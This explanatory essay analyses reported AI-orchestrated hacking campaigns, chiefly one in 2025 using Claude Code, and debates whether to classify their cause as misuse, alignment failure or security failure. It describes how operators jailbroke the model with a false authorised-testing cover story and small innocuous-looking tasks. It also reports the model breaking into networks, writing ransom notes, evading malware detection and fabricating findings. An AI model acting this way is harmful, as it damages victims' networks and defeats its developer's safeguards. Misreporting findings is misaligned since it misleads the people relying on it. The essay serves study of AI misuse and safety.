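# AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaigns and the problem of classifying their causes

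## The reported campaigns: what the attackers, the AI and the developer did

Cyber espionage is the theft of information from computer networks, usually by or for a state. In an AI-orchestrated campaign, the attackers hand much of the technical work to an AI system, which searches networks for weaknesses, breaks in and sorts what it finds, while people pick the targets and approve the bigger steps. The best-known case became public on 13 November 2025, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described an operation it had detected two months earlier. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, and reported that the group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations.

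The 2025 campaign fits more than one description. It looks like misuse, meaning harm that a user intends and causes with an AI system. It also looks like an alignment failure, meaning harm that arises because a model's goals or dispositions differ from the intended ones. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, and Claude did it. The campaign also looks like a security failure, meaning harm that arises because someone's protection was missing or failed. The description people choose may affect how they record the event, whether they have to report it, and what they try to fix.

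### Agents, jailbreaks and orchestration

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to write replies to requests. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to carry out a task with many steps. Software runs the model in a loop in which the model proposes an action and the software carries it out and returns the result. Claude Code is an agent for writing and running software. A programmer types a request in ordinary English, and Claude Code reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands. Users can connect it to other tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside programs.

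Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into a stranger's network. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a role-play jailbreak, the user claims a false identity or purpose.

Malicious hacking is easy to pass off as penetration testing, in which companies pay security firms to attack their networks and report the weak points. A tester scans, probes and tries passwords much as a criminal hacker would. The difference is that the tester has the network owner's permission, and a model that sees only the text of a request can't easily check for that.

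Orchestration means splitting an operation into tasks, assigning them to agents and tools, and using the results to choose the next step. In a human hacking team, the lead does this. In the 2025 campaign, purpose-built software and Claude did much of this work, and people stepped in at set points.

### How the 2025 campaign worked

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat reported four. Some news outlets reported that all 30 targets had been breached, which Anthropic never claimed.

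Before Claude did anything, the operators (the human attackers who directed it) had to build a framework: software that took a target's name, passed tasks to Claude Code, tracked progress and connected the agent to hacking tools. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system and the one that took the most human labour. Once the framework existed, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

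The operators relied mostly on open-source programs that penetration testers commonly use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote little malware of their own. They put their own effort into connecting these programs to the model.

The attackers used two methods together to get past Claude's training. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Their framework also split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which, in Anthropic's words, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Security engineers routinely check which services run on a server, for example, or whether a password works.

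Anthropic's published account does not make clear how much of the plan any single instance of Claude had access to. It describes Claude as lacking the wider malicious context, but also as the orchestration system that divided the attack into tasks for other instances of Claude. An instance that divided up the attack would have had access to more of the plan than one that received a single task. This difference matters a good deal in judging whether the operators deceived the model or merely gave it an excuse.

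Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Selecting targets | Very little | Chose the targets, started the framework, supplied the cover story |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Catalogued the servers, services and login systems of several targets in parallel | Gave general direction |
| 3. Finding weaknesses | Looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested whether the code worked | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
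| 4. Using stolen logins | Collected passwords and certificates inside the network and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Queried databases, extracted records, sorted them by intelligence value | Approved the final choice of data to take |
| 6. Keeping records | Wrote running documentation of the attack | Probably handed lasting access to other teams |

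The operators controlled the agent mainly through approval gates. It needed a human's agreement before the first break-in, before using stolen logins to move deeper into a network, and before the final removal of data. In its shorter web summary of the same title (2025), Anthropic estimated that humans made four to six such decisions per target and that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work overall.

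The full report gives two examples of how much time Claude and the operator each spent. Finding and exploiting one weakness took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Extracting data from one database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. In the database example, the human review came only at the end, after Claude had created a hidden account for later use and downloaded the results to a local system, so the gates did not cover every harmful step.

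Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It listed logins that did not work and presented some publicly available information as secret discoveries. The operators had to check all of its findings, which slowed them down. Anthropic regards these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is one of the few places in the report where Claude performs poorly as a hacker, which is some evidence that the report is candid.

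### Detection and response

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, when its sustained volume set off the company's monitoring. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. They used Claude to analyse the data. Afterwards, the company improved its classifiers (programs that scan usage for signs of abuse) and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it had been running before anyone noticed.

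The attackers used Claude Code as account holders and lied about why they were using it. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team (the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities), told two US House subcommittees that the campaign had not compromised the company or the model's internal code, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The House Committee on Homeland Security, which had invited him, labeled the event more cautiously than Anthropic had, using "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the headline of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

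### What outsiders could and could not check

Security companies that report an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, which other organisations can look for in their own logs. Anthropic published none, and it did not name any victims or identify the open-source tools. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf, that detections for them already existed, and that defenders could do nothing with the report.

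Reports of this kind can include the traces that Anthropic omitted. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed to one from October 2025, in which the security firm Volexity included them when describing another suspected Chinese group that used language models. A hacker who writes as djnn said in the month Anthropic's report came out that little in it was verifiable, and that it left out which tools were used, what information was stolen and who was at risk.

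Klein replied, in comments printed by CyberScoop, that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to give them to the general public. There are respectable reasons for such caution. The Debrief suggested that detailed logs and victims' names could help imitators and complicate police work. But while sharing with selected partners helps them protect themselves, it does not help other readers judge whether the account is right.

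In its web summary, Anthropic attributed the campaign to China with "high confidence" but did not give its grounds. Klein later cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and targets that matched what the Chinese Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The operators also worked roughly nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more he could not disclose. The Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected the accusation as unsupported by evidence.

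The overlaps in infrastructure would be the strongest of these grounds, but nobody outside Anthropic can inspect them. The office hours fit any disciplined team in the right time zone. Several people questioned the attribution, asking why Chinese state hackers would use an American commercial service. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought that such a group would more likely build something in-house, and concluded that these attackers wanted to be seen. That is a guess about motive, and it is compatible with the attribution. Anthropic has since softened its wording a little. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the operation as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", though the company did not present this as a retraction.

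Anthropic publicly corrected one claim in its web summary a day after making it. The company had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second at its peak, and changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is at least hundreds of times lower. The corrected rate is still faster than a person could type, so it still supports the claim of automation, but such a large error in such prominent evidence did not help the report's credibility.

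The full report and the web summary also differ slightly on what the operators told Claude. In the report, they claimed to work for security firms, while in the summary they told Claude that it worked for one. In both accounts, they falsely presented the work as authorized.

Other doubts were about plausibility. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", as quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. His disbelief is understandable, because Claude has turned down legitimate requests from many security professionals. Anthropic's explanation is that the attackers gave Claude a cover story and split the work into small tasks, and some outsiders found this credible. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science at Manchester Metropolitan University,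 thought the story was likely overstated, but he said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that certain details "ring true": the splitting of tasks, the errors that humans had to correct, and the escape of most of the targets.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but listed what she still could not tell from the report, including which tasks the AI had really sped up and how often humans had to step in. Most critics do not deny that somebody used Claude Code in real intrusions, but they dispute how new the attacks were, how much the model did alone and who was behind them. The public is relying on Anthropic's account for those points.

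### An earlier case: extortion with close human direction

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and blackmail its owners. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals and other healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Ransomware gangs usually encrypt their victims' files, but this criminal threatened to publish them instead. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and were occasionally higher.

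This criminal also used a cover story, claiming to be doing authorised security testing under support contracts. The claim was in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts work, which the criminal had also filled with attack methods and priorities for choosing targets.

The cover story of authorised testing explains less of Claude Code's behaviour in this case. Claude Code analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes, which threatened to publish people's salaries. A claim of authorised testing might explain a network scan, but it is hard to see how it explains these threats.

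Anthropic has described the division of labour in the extortion case in two ways. In August it said Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take. In November, comparing the case with the Chinese campaign, it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions can be true if a person started each step and Claude then planned the details. Still, the change shows how much an account of who did what depends on which other case the writer is comparing.

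### A later case: GTG-20006

By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that the approach it had seen in the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its main espionage example was GTG-20006, a group with at least one Russian-speaking member. Anthropic judged its findings consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

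Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. The group was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the entire mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and it stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

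AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. When one did, the agents kept rewriting the malware until it was no longer detected. The humans intervened mostly to adjust the stored instructions that drove this process. Anthropic's account mentions no false identity or other jailbreak, so it does not explain how the group got Claude to cooperate.

This time a second source covers part of the story. The group had broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to its own servers, which offered them malware disguised as software updates. Microsoft (2026) published its own investigation of these attacks on 31 July, six weeks before Anthropic's report. It had observed the attacks since early May, attributed them to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard that it calls Storm-2945, and found that "a significant portion" of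 the operations used AI. It also listed domains, addresses and file fingerprints that anyone can check.

Microsoft did not name Claude, and it thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for help with the investigation, so the two accounts are not fully independent, but some details match. Anthropic lists a Windows program called CloudSyncSvc among the group's malware, and Microsoft describes a spying program that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service". Microsoft had its own view of the victims' machines, so its account supports the attribution and the use of AI in the hotel attacks. The published evidence for the drone thefts and the identity records comes from Anthropic.

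The reception was warmer than in 2025. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Alexander Martin (2026) of the news site The Record wrote that security experts had largely applauded the report, which came with indicators of compromise. Martin also noted that Anthropic gave no figures for how much misuse it detects overall. Anthropic picked the three cases for being notable, so they cannot show how common such campaigns are or how often its safeguards stop one early.

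### Four contributions

Four parties or systems contributed to the 2025 campaign, and it is unclear which contribution should be classified as the cause. The operators chose the targets, lied to Claude and approved the break-ins. Claude found the weaknesses and did most of the technical work. Anthropic ran the service, and its monitoring did not stop the operators before some intrusions had succeeded. The victims' networks had flaws and stored passwords that an agent with ordinary tools could find.

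## What it means to name the cause of an incident

Each of the four contributions to the 2025 campaign was a cause of the thefts in an ordinary sense. If the operators had not wanted the data, they would not have attacked those networks. If Claude had refused the work, or Anthropic had noticed it sooner, the operation would have stalled, unless the operators had a replacement for Claude. If the victims' networks had had no exploitable flaws, the attacks would have failed.

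A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. A contributing cause is one of several factors that together produced the harm. When contributing causes differ in kind and none would have been enough alone, they form a mixed cause. In law, a proximate cause is one that a court considers closely enough connected with the harm to make someone liable for it. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a Hong Kong guide to the law, calls this decision "an evaluative judgment often guided by judicial common sense and policy".

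The but-for test can't choose among the four contributions, because all of them pass it. In the same way, a fire needs both oxygen and a spark. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them" (quoted in Hitchcock and Knobe 2009, *Cause and Norm*). On his view, the campaign has no single cause until someone picks one. Philosophers have several accounts of how people pick.

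### Four accounts of selection

Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) discusses a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. Together these conditions were sufficient, but without the short-circuit the rest would not have been. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

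In Mackie's notation, A is an INUS condition of a result P if "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Let P be the theft of data from one of the breached organisations, and let A be Claude's compliance. Then X is the combination of malicious operators, late detection and a vulnerable network, and Y covers every other way of stealing the same data, such as using a team of human hackers. The same analysis applies if A is any of the other three contributions, so all four are INUS conditions.

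Mackie needed a further idea to get from four conditions to one cause: the causal field, which is the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" might mean "Why did he get it now and not earlier?", and then the answer may be a dose of radiation. It might also mean "Why did he get it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not?", and then the answer can't be radiation, because all of the men were exposed to it.

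The same applies to the 2025 campaign. If the field is the roughly 30 organisations that the group targeted, they all faced the same operators using the same model under the same monitoring, so none of these can explain why only a handful of intrusions succeeded. The explanation has to be something that varied, such as the state of each network. If the field is everyone who used Claude Code that month, the operators stand out for their purpose. If it is everyone who asks Claude for help with hacking, some of whom it refuses, the distinguishing feature is whatever got these operators past its training. Mackie thought it "in general an arbitrary matter" whether a feature counts as part of the field or as a possible cause within it.

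In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré identified two principles by which lawyers and ordinary people separate causes from mere conditions. The first is abnormality, which makes a dropped match a cause of a fire and the oxygen a condition. The second concerns human choice. A third party's act breaks the chain between an earlier act and the harm only if it is a "free, voluntary and informed act", as Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* summarises it.

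By this test, the operators caused the thefts, because their free and informed decision to attack came between the flaws in the victims' networks and the loss of the data. Claude acted later still, but the operators had lied to it about the purpose of the work, so its actions were not informed and do not break the causal chain back to the operators. Similarly, a burglar who gets a locksmith to open a house by claiming to own it has still committed the burglary. The argument is weaker for any instance of Claude that had access to most of the plan. Hart and Honoré also had people in mind, so it is unclear whether a language model's act could ever count as free and voluntary.

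Some evidence suggests that people do judge this way. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, compared the two principles with recent experimental psychology and found both well supported by the evidence. This supports Hart and Honoré's account as a description of common sense, but it does not settle whether courts should follow common sense.

The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood (2014) distinguished three senses of "cause" in *On the So-Called Idea of Causation*, an essay from the 1930s later reprinted in an epidemiology journal. In the oldest sense, to cause an act is to give a free and responsible agent a motive for it. In the second, common in practical life, the cause is something we can bring about or prevent in order to bring about or prevent the effect. The third belongs to science, where Collingwood preferred to speak of laws and their instances. He also thought that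 people who use the practical sense would do better to talk about means and ends.

In the practical sense, a cause is something a person or organisation could change, so it depends on who is asking. Anthropic could not change the operators' aims, but it could change how Claude responds to claims of authorised testing and how quickly its monitoring detects misuse. For Anthropic, the causes were therefore Claude's compliance and late detection. A victim's security team could change neither of these, so for that team the cause was a flaw it could have patched or a password it should have secured. Anthropic's report lists changes to the company's detection systems and also recommends that security teams try AI for defence.

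Hitchcock and Knobe based their account on norms, which include what usually happens and what ought to happen. In an experiment they discuss, a university department keeps pens at the reception desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both do. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. The two acts were equally necessary for the problem. On average, participants rated their agreement with "Professor Smith caused the problem" at 5.2 on a seven-point scale, and they disagreed with the same statement about the assistant.

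Hitchcock and Knobe explain this by the alternatives that people consider. A student who fails a test could truthfully say that she would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher. She is more likely to think about how much she drank the night before, because that is worth changing. In the same way, people more readily imagine the professor obeying the rule than the assistant giving up a pen. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that the ordinary habit of picking out departures from a norm is useful because it tends to find the best thing to change, though they do not claim that people consciously look for it.

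Which cause one names for the 2025 campaign depends on the norm one has in mind. The operators violated legal and moral norms by lying and stealing, but their conduct was much less unusual by the standards of intelligence services, because states spy on each other constantly. Claude's behavior was unusual by a norm of proper functioning, because Anthropic had trained it to refuse this kind of work. The victims are the weakest candidates unless they neglected some basic precaution, since flaws in large networks are common.

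The campaign also fits poorly with the claim that this habit leads people to good targets for intervention. The operators broke the most serious norms, but they are the people a developer or security team is least able to influence.

### A worked example: degrees of responsibility

Unlike these accounts, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* quantifies how responsible a cause is for an outcome. It defines a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor alone. A factor that is not a cause scores 0.

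Their main illustration is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes for the winner is decisive without any other vote changing, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote could be decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

To apply this to the campaign, suppose that the harm happens only if four things are true together: the operators are malicious (O), Claude complies (C), Anthropic detects the activity late (D) and the target is vulnerable (V). In symbols:

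H = O ∧ C ∧ D ∧ V

where ∧ means "and". All four were true. Making any one of them false prevents the harm without any other change, so k is 0 in each case and each factor scores 1/(0+1) = 1. The scores add up to four because they are not shares of a fixed total.

Now suppose that the operators had a second model ready, one that would have done the same work on a service that would also have been slow to notice. Call this S:

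H = O ∧ V ∧ ((C ∧ D) ∨ S)

where ∨ means "or". If Claude had refused, the operators would have switched, and the theft would have gone ahead. For the theft to depend on Claude's compliance, one other fact has to change: the second model must be unavailable. So k is 1, and compliance scores 1/2. Late detection also scores 1/2, because banned operators would have switched too. The operators' malice and the target's vulnerability still score 1, since a second model makes up for neither. With two spare models, both would have to be unavailable, so k rises to 2.

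| Contributing cause | No spare model | One spare model | Two spare models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious operators | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude's compliance | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Late detection | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Vulnerable target | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula above needs an extra variable to score the spare model correctly, because it does not record which model did the work. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, which Billy's would otherwise have broken a moment later. Suzy scores 1/2, and Billy scores 0 because his rock never hit the bottle. A spare model that did none of the work is in Billy's position and should also score 0.

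Adding that variable creates a problem, because we can now hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit while imagining that Suzy did not throw. The bottle then survives with no other change, which would make k 0 and Suzy's score 1. But in that scenario Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle and misses. Chockler and Halpern suggest excluding such unreasonable scenarios. The score of 1/2 for Claude's compliance likewise depends on excluding the scenario in which the operators switch to the second model and it fails.

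Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) warn that the choice of equations can have a major effect on conclusions about causes. In the example, the score for late detection falls to 1/2 only if early detection would just have sent the operators to a second model. But Anthropic also warned affected organisations after it found the campaign. If an earlier warning had led a target to fix its network in time, a second model would not have helped the operators, and late detection would keep its score of 1.

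Nobody outside the group knows whether it had a second model ready. Anthropic wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", but acknowledged that it could see only how people use Claude. If Anthropic is right, Claude's compliance mattered less to the outcome than it seems to. But this reasoning has the odd consequence that a developer becomes less responsible whenever a competitor releases a model that will do the same job.

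The formula also leaves out things that matter for preventing the next theft. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three participants, where either 1 and 3 together or 2 and 3 together could have changed the result. Each participant gets 1/2, although participant 3 belongs to both pairs. The spare model is in participant 3's position, because preventing the theft through the models would have required dealing with the spare one and also getting either a refusal from Claude or earlier detection. Yet the spare model scores 0 for what actually happened.

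Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should expect their action to have, given what they know. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that it may be fairer to consider what someone should have known, as courts often do with doctors.

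Suppose the evidence in a session with Claude put the chance of a real attack at one in five, and no other model could have taken Claude's place. Claude's degree of blame for complying would be 1/5, compared with 1 for operators who knew exactly what they were doing. An instance of Claude that saw more of the plan would have had stronger evidence of an attack, and so a higher degree of blame. This calculation does not settle whether "blame" is the right word for a language model.

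*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that degrees of responsibility match, at least roughly, how people allocate it. But the definitions leave out intentions by design. In the example, a spy who plans a theft and a server with an old flaw both score 1. The score is useful for judging how replaceable a factor was, but not whether anyone did wrong.

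### Explaining, blaming and preventing

People name causes for different purposes, and the accounts above suit different ones. The psychologist Mark Alicke describes three criteria from the philosopher Joel Feinberg: the lantern, the handle and the stain. The lantern is the factor that makes an event understandable, the handle is the factor someone can use to prevent it, and the stain is the factor at fault.

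The explanation for the campaign depends on which part of it is in question. A few people could attack so many organisations at once because Claude did most of the technical work. Differences between the targets explain why some were breached and others were not. These explanations are compatible, and neither assigns blame.

Blame depends on what people knew, what they intended and what they owed to others. On any reasonable view, the operators bear the most blame. Anthropic would share it if its monitoring was slower than it should have been, and a victim would share it if it had ignored a known flaw. Judging either charge requires a standard of reasonable care and facts that Anthropic has not published, such as the date the campaign began.

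Prevention depends on who can act, at what cost, and with what effect. A developer can improve how a model responds to false claims of authorisation without having been at fault, just as a householder can buy a better lock after a burglary. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi tried to link blame to prevention. As Hitchcock and Knobe describe his proposal, the party who caused the harm is the one who could have avoided it at the lowest cost, and holding that party responsible gives it a reason to prevent the next one. It is hard to say who that party was in 2025. Patching one network may be cheap, but a developer's fix would protect every target at once, unless the attackers switched to another model.

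### The objection that selection is arbitrary

If the cause of an incident depends on the question being asked, naming a cause might only reveal the speaker's interests. The philosopher David Lewis took roughly this view, writing that he had nothing to say about the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people single out one cause and call the rest conditions. Mackie's remark that the boundary of the causal field is arbitrary suggests the same conclusion. If they are right, people who argue over whether the campaign was misuse or an alignment failure disagree only about emphasis.

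In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward replies that people's choices follow regular patterns and often serve a recognisable goal. When an effect needs two factors together, people favour the less normal one as the cause, as they did with the professor and the pens. When either factor would have been enough alone, they favour the more normal one. Some causal judgments do not seem to shift with normality, such as the judgment that Suzy's rock broke the bottle and Billy's did not, which holds however often either of them throws rocks.

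Woodward also points out that people sometimes choose badly by the standard of their own goals. This is a strong point against the charge of arbitrariness, because if the choice were arbitrary, it could not be mistaken. In the 2025 campaign, it would be a mistake to say that Claude's invented findings caused the thefts, whatever one's purpose in asking, because they slowed the operators down. It would also be a mistake to say that late detection explains why some targets escaped, because the same monitoring covered the attacks on all of them. And retraining Claude alone would be a poor way to prevent such thefts if the operators had another model ready.

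The experiments that Woodward relies on mostly use short stories about everyday life, with two or three factors and no dispute about the facts, so they do not show that investigators of a real intrusion would agree with each other. His reply also leaves people free to choose the question that suits them. In the lecture slides *Actual Causality*, Halpern imagines a driver who admits that it was pouring and that he was drunk, but insists that the cause of the accident was his faulty brakes, "so I'm suing GM".

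The driver may be right that he would not have crashed with good brakes, but he would be wrong to conclude that his drinking was not a cause. It is easy to make the same mistake about the campaign. Even if the operators' malice is the right answer to the question of who did wrong, Claude's training or Anthropic's monitoring may still have failed. Someone who names a single cause can avoid this mistake by saying which question it answers, and some methods of recording AI incidents avoid it by listing several causes.

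## Misuse: harm that the user intended

Anthropic presented the 2025 campaign as misuse from the start. Its report came from the team that investigates misuse of its models, and the report repeatedly says the operators manipulated Claude. Whether the campaign was misuse depends on the definition, and published definitions differ on whose intentions count.

### Three definitions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how the AI laboratory Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of intellectual work. The paper defines misuse as occurring when a user "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm" and the developer does not want this. It summarizes the danger as "the user is an adversary". It distinguishes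 misuse from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and from mistakes, in which the system causes such harm without knowing it.

They grouped dangers by who has the bad intent, because stopping a malicious person takes different measures from stopping a malicious AI system. They warn that many real cases will belong to more than one group.

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, gives a shorter definition of misuse: "the bad outcomes were wanted by the people involved". It omits the developer's wishes and leaves unclear who counts as involved. Anthropic ran the service that the operators used and did not want the thefts, so the 2025 campaign would not qualify on a literal reading. The definition covers the campaign only if "the people involved" means the people using the system. Grace was describing how others classify AI disasters,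 and she doubts that an outcome has to result from one party's values.

The third definition comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) derived her categories from more than 200 recorded incidents. She classifies a case as misuse only if the user or operator intended harm and the developer did not. If the developer also intended harm, she calls it "harm by design". Some critics of Anthropic's report thought that Chinese state hackers would more likely have built their own system. If they had, the same thefts would have been harm by design under Hoffmann's definition and outside DeepMind's definition of misuse, but still misuse under Grace's.

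Hoffmann also separates misuse from attacks on AI systems, such as jailbreaks, and notes that people often attack a system in order to misuse it. Under her scheme, the operators' use of a false identity was an attack on Claude, and the thefts that followed were misuse. Shah and colleagues do not make this distinction and treat jailbreaks as something a defence against misuse has to withstand.

### The argument, premise by premise

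The case for calling the 2025 campaign misuse runs as follows:

1. The operators chose the organisations to attack.
2. They intended to steal from them.
3. They lied to Claude to get help that Anthropic had trained it to refuse.
4. They approved the main escalations.
5. They received what Claude took.

Therefore, the thefts were harm that users intended and brought about with an AI system, against its developer's wishes.

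Strictly, the conclusion depends only on the intent, the use of Claude to carry it out, and Anthropic's opposition. The other premises are evidence for these three. Anthropic's opposition is the easiest to establish, because the company banned the accounts.

Anthropic says that human operators chose the targets. Once inside a network, Claude decided for itself which systems to go after. Anthropic's report calls this "self-directed targeting". In one breached network, Claude mapped the internal systems and picked out the databases and other valuable machines. The operators did not choose every computer, but this only slightly weakens the case for calling the campaign misuse, because they still chose which organisations to attack.

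No operator has confessed to intending to steal, so their intent has to be inferred from their actions. They had Claude sort the stolen material by intelligence value, and they made the final decisions about what to take and keep, which is hard to explain innocently. Even if the attackers wanted attention, as one outsider suggested, they chose to get it by breaking into other people's networks.

The user intended harm to every target, including those that Anthropic did not confirm as breached. For the unconfirmed targets, "attempted misuse" would be more exact, because all three definitions require harm or a bad outcome. People who track threats have reason to ignore this distinction. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) presents a method for scoring how concerning a Claude user's hacking is, and it gives a score to someone who builds working malware with clear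 malicious intent even if no victim is known.

The operators' lie about working for security firms is good evidence of what they knew, whether or not it deceived Claude. A tester with a real contract has no reason to invent an employer, and people who expect a developer to allow their work don't need to disguise it. Misuse doesn't require a lie, though, since someone who openly asks the model for help with a theft and gets it has also misused it.

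The premise about approvals is the weakest of the five. Anthropic's report describes one of the approval gates in two ways. In one passage, the operators authorised the use of stolen logins to move through a network. In another, they only reviewed the logins at that stage and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. The gates also did not cover every harmful step. But the argument does not need this premise, because operators who started the attack and approved nothing afterwards would still have intended the thefts. The approvals mainly help to rule out the rival explanation that the agent went further than its users wanted. The operators had several chances per target to stop it, and in the successful intrusions they told it to continue.

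Anthropic's evidence suggests that the operators got the intelligence they wanted before they handed their access to other teams. The company did not say where the data went after that. Receiving the data supports the claim about motive, but the operators would still have committed theft if they had lost the data afterward.

The campaign therefore counts as misuse under DeepMind's and Hoffmann's definitions, and under Grace's if the people involved are the users. The remaining doubts about the premises concern how closely the operators supervised Claude, but none of the definitions requires close supervision.

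### Four variants

Changing the facts of the campaign shows which of them the label depends on.

Suppose first that the operators had asked for valuable secrets from the chemical industry without naming any organisations. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who already work in a similar way, giving an AI agent a general goal and leaving the specifics to it. In one operation, AI agents did nearly all of the work as an affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. This is still misuse, because the affiliate intended to steal, and a person can intend that without knowing every victim's name.

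A broad goal that is lawful in itself is harder to classify. For example, a manager might ask an agent to find out what a rival company will charge next year, and the agent might break into the rival's email. This is misuse if the manager expected a break-in and not if the possibility never occurred to him, but he might also have suspected it and preferred not to ask. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in the middle. In unclear cases, she assumes the harm was unintended unless there is evidence to the contrary. She is writing about developers and the organisations that deploy AI systems, but the same difficulty arises with users. Her assumption avoids accusing people without evidence, but it also clears some people who intended harm and took care not to leave evidence of it.

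In the second variant, the agent attacks a target that nobody chose. One group in Anthropic's 2026 report came close to this: GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. They built an automated search for vulnerable systems that used each round's findings to expand the list of targets for the next. No human had to pick each new target, but the operators wanted the search to find more victims, so an attack on a target from that list would be misuse.

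The answer changes if the agent goes against its users' wishes. Suppose the operators of the 2025 campaign had told Claude to leave hospitals alone and it had attacked one anyway. Their malice would explain why Claude was hacking at all, but they would not have intended the harm to the hospital.

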